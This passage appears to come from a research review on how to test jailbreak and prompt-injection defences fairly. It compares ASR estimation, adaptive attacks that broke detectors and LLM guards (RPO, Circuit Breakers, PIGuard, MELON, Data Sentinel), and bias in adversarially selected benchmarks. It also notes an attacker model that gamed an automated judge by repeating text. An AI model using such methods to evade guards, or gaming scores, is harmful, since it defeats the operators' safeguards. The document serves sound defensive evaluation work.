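Their method sends the new model a small random sample of the prompts. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers compare these numbers with those of models they have already tested, and predict the new model's ASR from the ASRs of the models that answer most like it. They combine this prediction with the ASR observed on the sample. The observed ASR has a weight of 17% when the sample is one prompt and 84% when it is 50 prompts.

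They use the estimates to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of models and score the resulting list on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.25 and a perfect list gets 1. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, which is about 98% fewer prompts than the full test uses. The comparison with other models helps most when the sample is tiny. Compared with simply counting successes, it reduced the average error by about five percentage points with five prompts but only 0.3 points with 50, so most of the saving at 50 prompts comes from ordinary sampling.

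A statistical method borrowed from school testing also did well. It uses earlier models' results to estimate how difficult each prompt is, so it can adjust for a sample with unusually easy or difficult prompts. With five prompts, its average error was 12.5 points alone and 10.8 when combined with the other two methods.

These estimates show roughly how vulnerable a model is overall, but not how well each attack works against it. Suppose a guard stops 18 of 19 equally common attacks and always lets the last one through. A random sample of ten prompts would miss that attack 58% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it 7% of the time. The guard's worst-case ASR is 100%, but its average is about 5%, so it would look safe on most small samples.

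Helm and colleagues did not test the prediction on models with guards. In their closest test, they gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. The combined method scored 0.73 with 10 prompts and 0.86 with 50 in this test. A system prompt can act as a defence, so the result is encouraging for defences such as the self-reminder. Guards may be harder to predict, because two guards that return the same stock refusal can look alike on a few prompts and still miss different attacks.

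One study tested whether a defence chosen for one model works on others. The defence was an example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before each prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers picked the best of 220 examples and tried it on the other models. It worked better on models that answered similarly to the one it was picked for. Using only three well-chosen models to pick the examples kept 93% to 99% of the reduction in attack success rate achieved with all 23. This suggests that a few carefully chosen target models could replace many in a test of defences, although this may not hold for other types of defence. The examples also made models refuse many more harmless requests.

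### Testing with fewer requests

The simplest way to test more attacks with the same computing power is to use fewer requests. Beyer and colleagues criticise small test sets but also give practical reasons for using them. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per request, so a larger set would shut out researchers with little computing power. Smaller sets also let researchers try ideas faster, and they are good enough when an effect is large. For example, one study used only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to particular models had very high ASRs.

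Testing each attack on fewer requests makes its measured success rate less precise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Luo and Han tested five attacks on 100 requests, and could have tested all 19 on 26 requests each with roughly the same number of tests. The standard error of an ASR near 50% would then have risen from 5 points to about 10 (calculated here). Samples that small could still reveal an attack that succeeds on nearly every request, as SeqBreak did against Llama Guard 3, but they couldn't separate GuardReasoner from Llama Guard 3, whose average reductions as output guards differ by 0.2 points.

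A small sample can also create more work for other researchers than it saves. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without explaining how they had chosen them. To compare fairly with such a paper, other researchers have to rerun the older methods on the same requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend using full datasets where possible, and otherwise small subsets that a dataset's creators fix in advance.

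Testers could also run every attack against every defence on a small sample of 26 requests, then run each attack that got past at least one defence against all the defences on a larger set of new requests. Every defence would then face the same attacks in the second round, including any that had beaten only other defences. The new requests matter because the chosen attacks' scores on the first 26 would be too high on average. The procedure would still miss attacks that rarely succeed, and it would need fewer runs than a full grid only if the first round eliminated enough attacks.

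## Attacks designed against each defence

A full grid contains only attacks that someone has already written. An attacker who has studied a defence can write a new one, and testers can find out how well it works only by trying to write it themselves. Researchers first argued about this in work on image classifiers. In that field, an adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it.

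### Ten detectors and attackers who knew about them

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Such a detector does much the same job as a guard in front of a language model. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They began with an attacker who does not know the detector exists, like someone replaying a static jailbreak against a guard. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its internal parameters.

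The uninformed attacker uses a program that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. For an original picture x and an altered picture x′, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × L(x′),

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, L(x′) falls as the wrong label becomes more likely, and c balances the two aims. To get past one of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner added a term D(x′), which falls to zero once the altered picture looks as ordinary to the detector as a typical training picture:

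‖x′ − x‖² + c × (L(x′) + D(x′)).

Such a program can nearly always succeed if it is allowed to change the picture enough, so the useful measure is how much change it needs. By this measure, five of the ten methods gave no protection against informed attackers, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Six had done much worse than expected even against the uninformed attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack program than the developers had. One detector caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. It caught only 81% of those from the stronger program, and it rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

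The table shows results for four of the methods on pictures of handwritten digits. Without a defence, the average change needed was 2.05.

| Defence | Uninformed attacks stopped | Average change an informed attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detecting network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Blurring the picture | 80% | about 2.05 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 75% | 3.68 |

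The random method stopped the fewest uninformed attacks but was by far the hardest of the four for an informed attacker to beat. Someone choosing a defence from the first column alone would have picked the extra label, which made the informed attacker change the picture only about 10% more. The methods may reject different numbers of ordinary pictures, so the first column is not an exact comparison, but its contrast with the second is too large to dismiss.

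One of the other detectors shows how a defence can do well against one attack program and still be easy to beat. It worked on handwritten digits because the program altered pixels near the border, which are almost always blank in real examples. An attack doesn't need to alter those pixels. When Carlini and Wagner restricted the changes to features that don't affect the border, the detector no longer detected them.

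The results also depended on how skilfully they designed each attack. Their first informed attack on the random method followed a recipe that had beaten other detectors, but the method still caught 60% of the examples. They found that the method's score varied too widely in size for the attack program to balance it against its other aims. With a new objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence worked fairly well.

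Attackers did not always need the detector's parameters. To test the extra-label defence, Carlini and Wagner let an attacker train a copy of the system on half of the training data and attack the copy. The resulting examples fooled the real system 98% of the time, as often as in the same experiment without the defence.

### The undefended model as a check on the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned experience of this kind into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They recommend that a tester whose attack fails remove the security components and run it again on the undefended model. If it still fails, something is probably wrong with the attack, and its failure against the full defence is little evidence that the defence works. They also recommend trying any new attack on defences that other researchers have already broken.

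Luo and Han use the undefended model to decide which attacks are worth running. The check in the guidelines only shows that an attack is working properly, and an attack that passes may still be a poor choice against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, because each one makes assumptions about the model, and the best attack on one model can do much worse on another.

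The guidelines say that a defence has to survive unadapted attacks, but they call tests that use only such attacks "of very limited utility" and say there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, and the guidelines say that they regret not having made this explicit. The guidelines also advise against publishing a large table of similar, unadapted attacks. They recommend a shorter table of more varied attacks, each carefully tuned, which is close to the opposite of filling a full grid with replayed prompts.

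Several of the recommended checks would be easy to apply to jailbreaks. If doubling the number of search steps raises the ASR, the attack had stopped too early. An attack designed for a defence should also do better against it than general-purpose attacks do, and if it doesn't, the designers have probably made a mistake.

Carlini and colleagues would score each defence by the most successful attack on each individual picture, and they reject comparisons such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y". For jailbreaks, the score would be the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Testers could then compare scores even if they used different attacks on different defences, although a defence tested only with weak attacks would look better than it should.

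### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

In 2017 almost no developers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks. By 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to see whether the better tests had produced better defences. They got around all thirteen. The table shows how often four of the defended classifiers still gave the right label under attack.

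| Defence | How it works | Published result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Makes the network's responses jump, which misleads attack programs | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combines several networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines networks that each do part of the task | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends each picture with others before labelling it | about 57% | 43.9% |

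All four results are for the same set of small colour pictures, but the limit on how much an attack could change a picture varied, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

Mixup Inference shows how much the choice of attack matters. Without the defence, the classifier correctly labelled 42.5% of attacked pictures. With it, accuracy was 63.4% when the attacker ignored the defence and about 57% under the developers' own adaptive attack. The developers had averaged the results of several attacks that each worked badly. Tramèr and colleagues ran one attack through the whole defence, including the blending, and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The defence's apparent benefit fell from 21 percentage points to 14 and then to about one.

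Tramèr and colleagues broke Ensemble Diversity with more thorough attacks rather than a new idea. Accuracy dropped from 48% to 26% when they tripled the size of each search step, and to 10% when they also raised the number of steps to 250. Three repetitions brought it to 7%. A different kind of search on the remaining pictures lowered it to 5%, and repeating that search a few times lowered it to zero. The estimate of the defence's robustness therefore depended on when they stopped.

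Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing it to suit the new defence. An attack reused this way is not really adaptive, and neither is GCG when researchers run it unchanged against a jailbreak guard. Tramèr and colleagues designed every attack by reading each defence's paper and code, guessing where the defence was weak and testing the guess. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". When they sent their results to the developers, one team did not reply and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

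### Two jailbreak defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to language models in October 2025. Of the 12 defences they tested, only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten deal with prompt injection, where the hostile text is hidden in data instead of coming from the user. The results for the two problems should be considered separately, because a filter that recognises one kind of hostile text may not recognise the other.

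Nasr and colleagues attacked both jailbreak defences using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success. The attacker was a language model without safety training, which also received the section of the defence's paper explaining how the defence works. It proposed a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions for each request and adjusted the attacking model to produce more prompts like those that scored well.

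RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) uses an optimisation program to choose text meant to make harmful answers less likely, and adds that text to the prompt. An attack using reinforcement learning achieved an attack success rate of 98% against RPO, and a version of GCG run with RPO in place achieved 96%. Circuit Breakers trains the model itself with examples of attacks, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on every request.

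Nasr and colleagues do not report how often the same attacks succeed without the two defences. But an undefended ASR cannot exceed 100%, so RPO can have reduced the ASR of the reinforcement-learning attack by at most 2 percentage points, and Circuit Breakers cannot have reduced it at all.

Automated judges are a particular worry in such a test, because a program that learns from a score can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. In a test of StruQ, one of the prompt-injection defences, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a piece of text many times, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

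These results are strong, but there are only two, and neither defence is a guard, the type Luo and Han mainly recommend. Evidence on how well guards withstand attacks designed for them comes from research on prompt injection.

### Ten defences against prompt injection

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model handles tasks with email, calendars and chat. The attacker hides text in the data to try to make the model take an action the user did not request. Nasr and colleagues used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They compared AgentDojo's standard attack, a static template, with an automated search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades the results. The search is limited to 800 queries per combination, and against guards it also receives the guard's confidence score.

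The table averages the published results over four target models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of that Llama model trained to resist injections. The last column shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the models completed.

| Defence | Static template, ASR | Search, ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.5% | 92.8% | 69% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 14.3% | 86.0% | 65% |
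| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 12.5% | 90.8% | 70% |
| Protect AI (guard) | 13.0% | 89.8% | 36% |
| PIGuard (guard) | 0.3% | 61.3% | 40% |
| PromptGuard (guard) | 16.3% | 90.8% | 69% |
| Model Armor (guard) | 16.3% | 77.5% | 57% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 5.8% | 84.8% | 60% |

Most of the systems look fairly safe against the static template, mainly because the template is weak. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Against MetaSecAlign, the search reached an attack success rate of 96%, whereas the developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks.

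PIGuard held up best of the added defences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the search succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 100% without a guard. On the averages in the table, PIGuard lowers the ASR by 99% against the template but by only 34% against the search. The models also completed only 40% of their ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 69% without it.

The template also ranked PIGuard as the best defence, so its ranking was of some use. But it put Model Armor level with PromptGuard in last place, whereas the search put Model Armor second. The order in the middle is uncertain because there were seven defences and the search was run once for each case. But the 13-point gap between Model Armor and PromptGuard under the search appears on all four models.

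MELON depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the model a second time with a different request, and if the model takes the same action in both runs, it concludes that the data contains an injection. The search program succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama even without a description of MELON, because some of its texts happened to trigger the action only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description of the defence, it quickly learned to produce such texts, and the ASR rose to 95%.

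Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on other tasks. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in data, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it in every case. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the data, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign of an injection. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues made the target model do a different task from the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

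### When undefended models are a good guide

For defences that only add text to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeed with and without the defence. This favours Luo and Han's method for these defences, since the attacks that do best on the undefended model are then a sensible choice for the test. In the full grid in *JailbreakRadar*, a self-reminder hardly changed the ranking of the attacks, which supports the same conclusion.

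The static template's results on Gemini 2.5 Pro also fit. It succeeded in 30% of cases without a defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting's effect on the search program fits less neatly. On GPT-5 Mini, it lowered the program's ASR from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences offer no improvement in robustness. A drop of 28 points over 80 cases is larger than the choice of cases would normally produce, but the search's results also vary a good deal from run to run.

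The argument applies to defences that add instructions and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Extending it to paraphrasing would be risky, because paraphrasing rewords the whole prompt and changed the order of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' grid. The argument also does not mean that old prompts are enough to measure how weak a defence is, since an attacker may need new wording even if the general approach stays the same.

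Replayed and adaptive attacks lead to broadly the same conclusion about RPO's type of defence. Using mostly replayed attacks, Luo and Han found that modifying the prompt lowered ASR by less than a third on average, which would be reason enough to reject such a defence. The adaptive attacks on RPO give a stronger reason to reject it.

The results for Prompt Guard are harder to reconcile. Prompt Guard 2 roughly halved ASR in Luo and Han's experiment, but PromptGuard made almost no difference in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues probably tested the same version, since they name version 2 when describing a related competition with human attackers, but the tasks differed. Luo and Han gave the guard jailbreak prompts, many of which resemble well-known attacks, whereas the AgentDojo attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests look more like office messages.

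Adaptation cannot be the main reason for the difference, because PromptGuard also let through nearly all of the static template's successes. The AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence of how well PromptGuard would stop jailbreaks designed to get past it. The best hint is in Luo and Han's own data, where Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the ASR of ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to write new prompts.

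### What automation does to cost and effort

Designing attacks by hand takes expert time, some of which goes into rebuilding the defences. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 analysis in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. Published code has removed some of that work. Seven of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner studied came without code, while Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen they studied.

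A program that adapts its own attacks saves more of the expert's time. Nasr and colleagues used the same search program on all the defences in the AgentDojo table without tuning its settings for each one, and its ASR was above 80% on most combinations of model and defence. This weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, they made that claim about image classifiers, before language models could read a description of a defence and suggest ways around it. AutoAttack uses a fixed set of methods, so it cannot adapt to a defence in this way.

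The number of queries is not prohibitive either. With a limit of 800 queries per case, testing one defence on one model takes at most 64,000 for the 80 cases, not far above the 56,900 that replaying Luo and Han's full list of 19 attacks would take for 100 requests. The search usually needs fewer. In the cases where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

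These figures exclude the models that write and grade the attempts, which could take more computing power than the queries to the target. A single AgentDojo query may also involve several steps. Nasr and colleagues did not try to limit the computing power they used.

Even so, a test of Luo and Han's recommendations looks feasible. With 800 queries for each of 100 requests on two models, testing three combinations of defences would take at most 480,000 queries, about half as many as the attack tests on their 33 basic set-ups. It would also fill a gap, because Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guards but give no ASRs for combinations.

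Automation also makes it easier to put equal effort into attacking each defence. If every defence faces the same program with the same limits, a tester can't accidentally try harder against one than another. Equal limits don't guarantee equally good attacks, though, because a program that receives a guard's confidence score has a clear advantage over one that receives only a stock refusal. A fair comparison would give the program the same kind of feedback from every defence and an equally full description of each.

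People are still involved, since Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring method for each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning. A poor method would have made the defence look stronger. The search also tends to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries. In the cases that both the program and human competitors attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the humans together succeeded in all of them. PIGuard's 71% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

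### The charge of cherry-picking

Luo and Han's objection to selecting attacks against particular defences fails when the claim is only that a defence can be broken. A researcher who tries fifty attacks and reports only the best has still found a lower bound on the defence's worst-case ASR. Cherry-picking misleads when the chosen example is presented as typical, but an attack does not have to be typical to show that a defence has a weakness.

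The attack must really succeed under the conditions the defence was meant for. The best of fifty attacks may have succeeded partly by luck, so testers should repeat it on new requests, though luck matters little when the ASR is 98%. Judge errors matter more, especially when a program has had thousands of chances to find them. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits that the developers set for the attacker. An operator who never reveals a guard's confidence scores could fairly ask how well the search would work without them, but Carlini and colleagues would not accept secrecy about the guard's design as a limit.

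Researchers can also cherry-pick the defences. When Tramèr and colleagues expected two defences to fail in the same way, they tested only one. They state that they report every defence they initially selected, whatever the result. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of prompt-injection defences that make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Their own attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences in most of the AgentDojo cases. They explain this choice and point out that such defences suit only some tasks. Because of the omission, the failure of all 12 defences they tested does not give a failure rate for defences in general.

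The objection is strongest when researchers use tailored attacks to rank defences. On Llama, the search initially had an ASR of 61% against PIGuard and 76% against MELON. After Nasr and colleagues gave it a description of MELON, the gap grew from 15 points to 34. They do not report a similar second attempt on PIGuard, so some of PIGuard's lead may reflect the attention that MELON received. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the results for all 12 defences are even harder to compare, because they followed each defence's original test and so used different benchmarks. The seven added defences in the AgentDojo table are easier to compare because they share a benchmark, a search program and a query limit, but the attacker did not have the same information about each one.

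## Whether prompts picked to beat one system give fair comparisons

Experiments can measure how much choosing prompts to beat one system disadvantages it in a comparison, and whether similar systems are disadvantaged too. The most thorough experiment was done in 2021 on tests of language understanding, not jailbreaks.

### Filtering test questions against one model

By 2021, language models were outscoring people on some standard tests, and researchers had begun to make the tests harder by removing questions that a strong model found easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined whether this is fair to the model used to filter the questions. They used 18 models and four sets of questions, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on everyday situations.

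The filtering model first turns each question into a list of numbers. A program called AFLite then trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the converted training data and discards every test question that at least 75% of them answer correctly. It repeats the process until it finds few easy questions to remove. In most cases, AFLite removed more than half of the test questions in the first round.

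The remaining questions were harder for almost all the models. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after the strongest model had filtered it, none scored above 45%, which is not far above guessing. The ranking of the models also changed depending on the filter. Part of this is chance, because a few questions can change a model's place when all the scores lie between about 35% and 45%.

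Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when it took a test that it had filtered itself. None rose, and the only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which had little or no room to. Phang and colleagues trained the copy that took the test separately from the copy that did the filtering, so regression to the mean in one copy's answers does not fully explain the fall.

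Questions that people had written to fool a particular model showed signs of the same effect. On two sets of such questions, most models did no better than guessing, but the targeted model did clearly worse than guessing.

Filtering also favoured questions with doubtful answers. Human annotators agreed with one another 88.5% of the time on the full version of one set and 73.2% on the version filtered by the strongest model. A similar problem could arise with jailbreaks. If researchers collect prompts that a guard lets through, some of them may be harmless.

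Bowman, one of the team, argues for a stricter conclusion in his lecture slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He points out that any system, or even a person, would score zero on a test made up only of its own mistakes, however rare they are. He calls adversarial collection "unfixably broken" for benchmarks, but accepts it for studying how a model behaves and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. A guard that stops 999 of every 1,000 attack prompts would stop none in a test made from the prompts it missed, so the ASR on that test does not measure how common the guard's weakness is.

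### Later evidence

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) targeted each of three small open models in turn. They took 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and searched for small edits that made the target answer wrongly. They then gave the edited questions to all three models.

The target always lost the most accuracy, though the sample is small. When the edits replaced words, the target's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on average and that of the other two models by 6.5. When the edits changed single characters, the target lost about 12 points and the others about 3 (calculated from the published scores). Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the difference rarely exceeded 5 points, but it did in every comparison in their own figures. The word edits made against Qwen2-7B moved it from first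 place to second, one point ahead of the last model.

Evidence from other benchmarks is less clear. *TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 437 questions filtered against a version of GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered questions. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. This could be because the filtering biased the questions against GPT-3, or because the unfiltered questions are easier for every model. Nobody can now repeat the filtering, because the version of GPT-3 used for it is no longer available.

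Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two Gemini models scored below 70% on each. They concede that the tasks may not allow a fair comparison between these two models and others, but the results show no obvious penalty for Gemini models. The Gemini reasoning model they had used scored 20.2% overall, between o3-mini (44.8%) and DeepSeek R1 (6.8%). A newer relative of the other Gemini model scored highest among models without special training in reasoning. However, all of these models might have scored differently on tasks made difficult for another company's models.

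Kazemi and colleagues also describe a bias that a ranking might not reveal. One Gemini model solved long logical expressions by writing computer code, so they replaced parts of the expressions with factual statements. If they had developed the task against a model that did not use code, they might have stopped earlier and left it too easy for models that did. Jailbreak testers face the same problem if they stop improving an attack as soon as it beats guard A. The attack may lack something it needs against guard B, and B will then look stronger than it is.

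*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its material. The researchers checked whether this gave those families an advantage. Two of the five did noticeably better than models from other families, which the researchers attribute to strong safety training. The check used only three models for comparison, so it could easily have missed a small bias.

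### Selecting jailbreak prompts on a group of models

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, selected prompts on four small open models, two from the Llama family, one Gemma and one OLMo. They ran four attack methods on these development models for 200 harmful requests and put all the resulting prompts in one pool. They then chose 500 prompts from the pool by each of four rules:

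- Random selection ignores how well the prompts worked.
- RankBySuccess takes the prompts that beat the most development models.
- BestPerGoal goes through the requests repeatedly, each time taking the most successful prompt left for that request.
- CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for every request and fills the remaining places as RankBySuccess does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the selections on ten other models. They treat two models as distinguishable on a test if the 95% confidence intervals of their attack success rates do not overlap.

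| Rule | Average ASR | Pairs of models told apart, out of 45 | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 53.1% | 39 | 66.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 32 | 66.9% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 38 | 85.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 34 | 81.0% |

RankBySuccess raised the average ASR by almost 29 points over random selection, so success on the development models was a good predictor of success on the others. But it also made the models harder to tell apart, because their ASRs are closer together when most prompts work on most models. Its prompts did not succeed on a wider range of requests than randomly selected ones, because it left out 22.5% of the requests and kept several prompts for many of the rest.

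BestPerGoal had a somewhat lower ASR but distinguished almost as many pairs as random selection. This trade-off disappeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with multi-turn attacks. In that experiment, CombinedSelection had the highest ASR and also distinguished the most pairs, 36 compared with 28 for BestPerGoal.

To check for bias, the researchers removed the Llama models from the development group, selected new prompts, and tested other Llama models. They did the same with Gemma.

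| Family removed | Model tested | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama-3-8B-RR | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

All four changes are in the direction that a bias against the family would produce, but they are small enough to be chance. Selecting the prompts on fewer models may also have made them slightly weaker in general. Only one of the four models moved in the ranking, by one place. When Zhang and colleagues built a new set with none of the original 500 prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order (calculated from the published correlation).

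These results are much more encouraging than those of Phang and colleagues, who ranked the same models they had used for filtering. Zhang and colleagues left their development models out of the ranking. Their check suggests that relatives of a development model are put at little disadvantage, but it does not show that the development models themselves could be ranked fairly.

Prompts selected on four undefended models succeeded only 7% of the time against Llama-3-8B-RR, so it ranked as the safest model. (This figure contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that every model they tested had an ASR above 60%.) Judging by its name, the model was trained with Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues broke completely. The low score gave no indication of how badly this defence would do against an adaptive attack.

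### Selecting prompts with one defence

Choosing attacks to beat one defence would matter less if those attacks also worked against others. Li, Liu and colleagues provide evidence on this in *One Model Transfer to All* (2025), with an attack called ArrAttack. They began with a program that rewords harmful requests until an undefended Llama 2 model answers them. They then used SmoothLLM, the defence that randomly alters copies of a prompt, to find which of the successful prompts still worked after small changes. They trained one model on these results to score how robust a prompt is, and another on high-scoring prompts to write new ones.

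Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, which shows how much the scoring contributes. The table averages their results for Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. DPP, like RPO, adds optimised text to the prompt.

| Defence | Rewording alone | Rewording with robustness scoring | Full ArrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 24.1% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
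| Paraphrasing | 42.2% | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| RPO | 45.1% | 67.5% | 75.3% |
| DPP | 13.9% | 23.1% | 29.9% |

The scoring model learned only from SmoothLLM, but it raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 25 points against both SmoothLLM and paraphrasing, by 22 against RPO and by 9 against DPP. It slightly lowered the ASR on undefended models, so a tester who chose attacks by their results on those models would have preferred the version without the scoring model.

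SmoothLLM did not lose much in the comparison either. On average, the four defences kept the same order with and without the scoring, though on Vicuna SmoothLLM fell from second place to third, behind RPO. A prompt that still makes sense after random changes to its letters will often still work after rewording or with an added reminder, which may be why the selected prompts also worked so well against the other defences.

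That explanation does not extend to guards, which Li and colleagues did not test. All six defences in their full experiment change the prompt, add text to it or alter how the model chooses its words. A prompt selected to get past one guard may exploit a gap in that guard's training data that another guard's data does not have.

In the full experiment, ArrAttack's average attack success rate over six defences and three models was 57.7%, compared with 34.0% for the best earlier attack, a version of AutoDAN. But these figures come from the same judge that the rewording program used to decide which prompts had worked, so ArrAttack may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, ArrAttack averaged 42.8% and the best earlier attack, ReNeLLM, averaged 32.4%. If SmoothLLM is also left out, because it was used to build ArrAttack, the averages are 44.6% for ArrAttack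 and 37.1% for the best earlier attack (calculated from the published results), which reduces ArrAttack's lead from about 24 points to about 8.

Li and colleagues also allowed it a large number of new prompts per request, up to 50 on Vicuna and Guanaco and up to 200 on Llama 2. The sizes of their three lists of requests imply that they had already used at least 145 of the 196 test requests to train the scoring model. But they kept the test requests separate from those used to train the model that writes the prompts.

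### Tests that favour a defence

Some developers have tested a defence on attacks it already stopped, but the documented cases do not show that they chose the attacks for that reason. MetaSecAlign, for example, did well on a public benchmark's standard attacks before it failed against the search by Nasr and colleagues, but using such a benchmark is normal practice.

The experiments by Li and colleagues show how easily this can happen by accident. AmpleGCG, which produces unreadable suffixes, succeeded on 94% of requests to the undefended models and on 2.6% with SmoothLLM. A developer who used AmpleGCG alone could report that SmoothLLM reduces ASR by 97%. But against SmoothLLM, the version of AutoDAN in the same experiment succeeded on 27.6% of requests, and ArrAttack on 59.2%. AmpleGCG was also the strongest of the earlier attacks on the undefended models, so the developer could have chosen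 it by Luo and Han's rule, without looking at SmoothLLM's results, and still have overstated SmoothLLM's effectiveness.

Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a program to reword MMLU questions to raise Qwen2.5-7B's score without changing other models' scores. Qwen's accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, but only after they set the program to give almost all the weight to Qwen's score. A Llama model's accuracy fell from 64% to 48% on the same questions. Qwen was already ahead, so the two models' ranking did not change, but its lead grew from 17 points to 38.

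### Keeping selection and comparison apart

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly. For jailbreak defences, testers could select the same number of prompts against each defence and then run the full set against all of them. Every defence would then face some prompts chosen to beat it. This does not remove doubtful prompts, since Phang and colleagues found that filtering with each model favoured questions on which people disagreed.

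Holding some systems out of attack selection, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a stronger safeguard. Testers could select attacks on one group of guards and rank only the guards outside it. To rank all the guards, they could test each one with attacks selected on the others. Each guard would then face a slightly different set of prompts, but the rankings in *Jailbreak Distillation* changed little when Zhang and colleagues varied the development group. Guards trained on the same data should be held out together, because an attack selected on one may work unusually well against the others.

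A statistical correction can help if the hard prompts come from the right place. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, divide test items by difficulty, h, and write a system's overall score as

score = Σ p(h) × R(h),

where p(h) is the share of items with that difficulty and R(h) is the system's score on them. Suppose a guard stops 95% of easy attack prompts and 40% of hard ones. It will stop 67.5% in a test where half the prompts are hard. If only 10% of the prompts in the original collection are hard, the corrected figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

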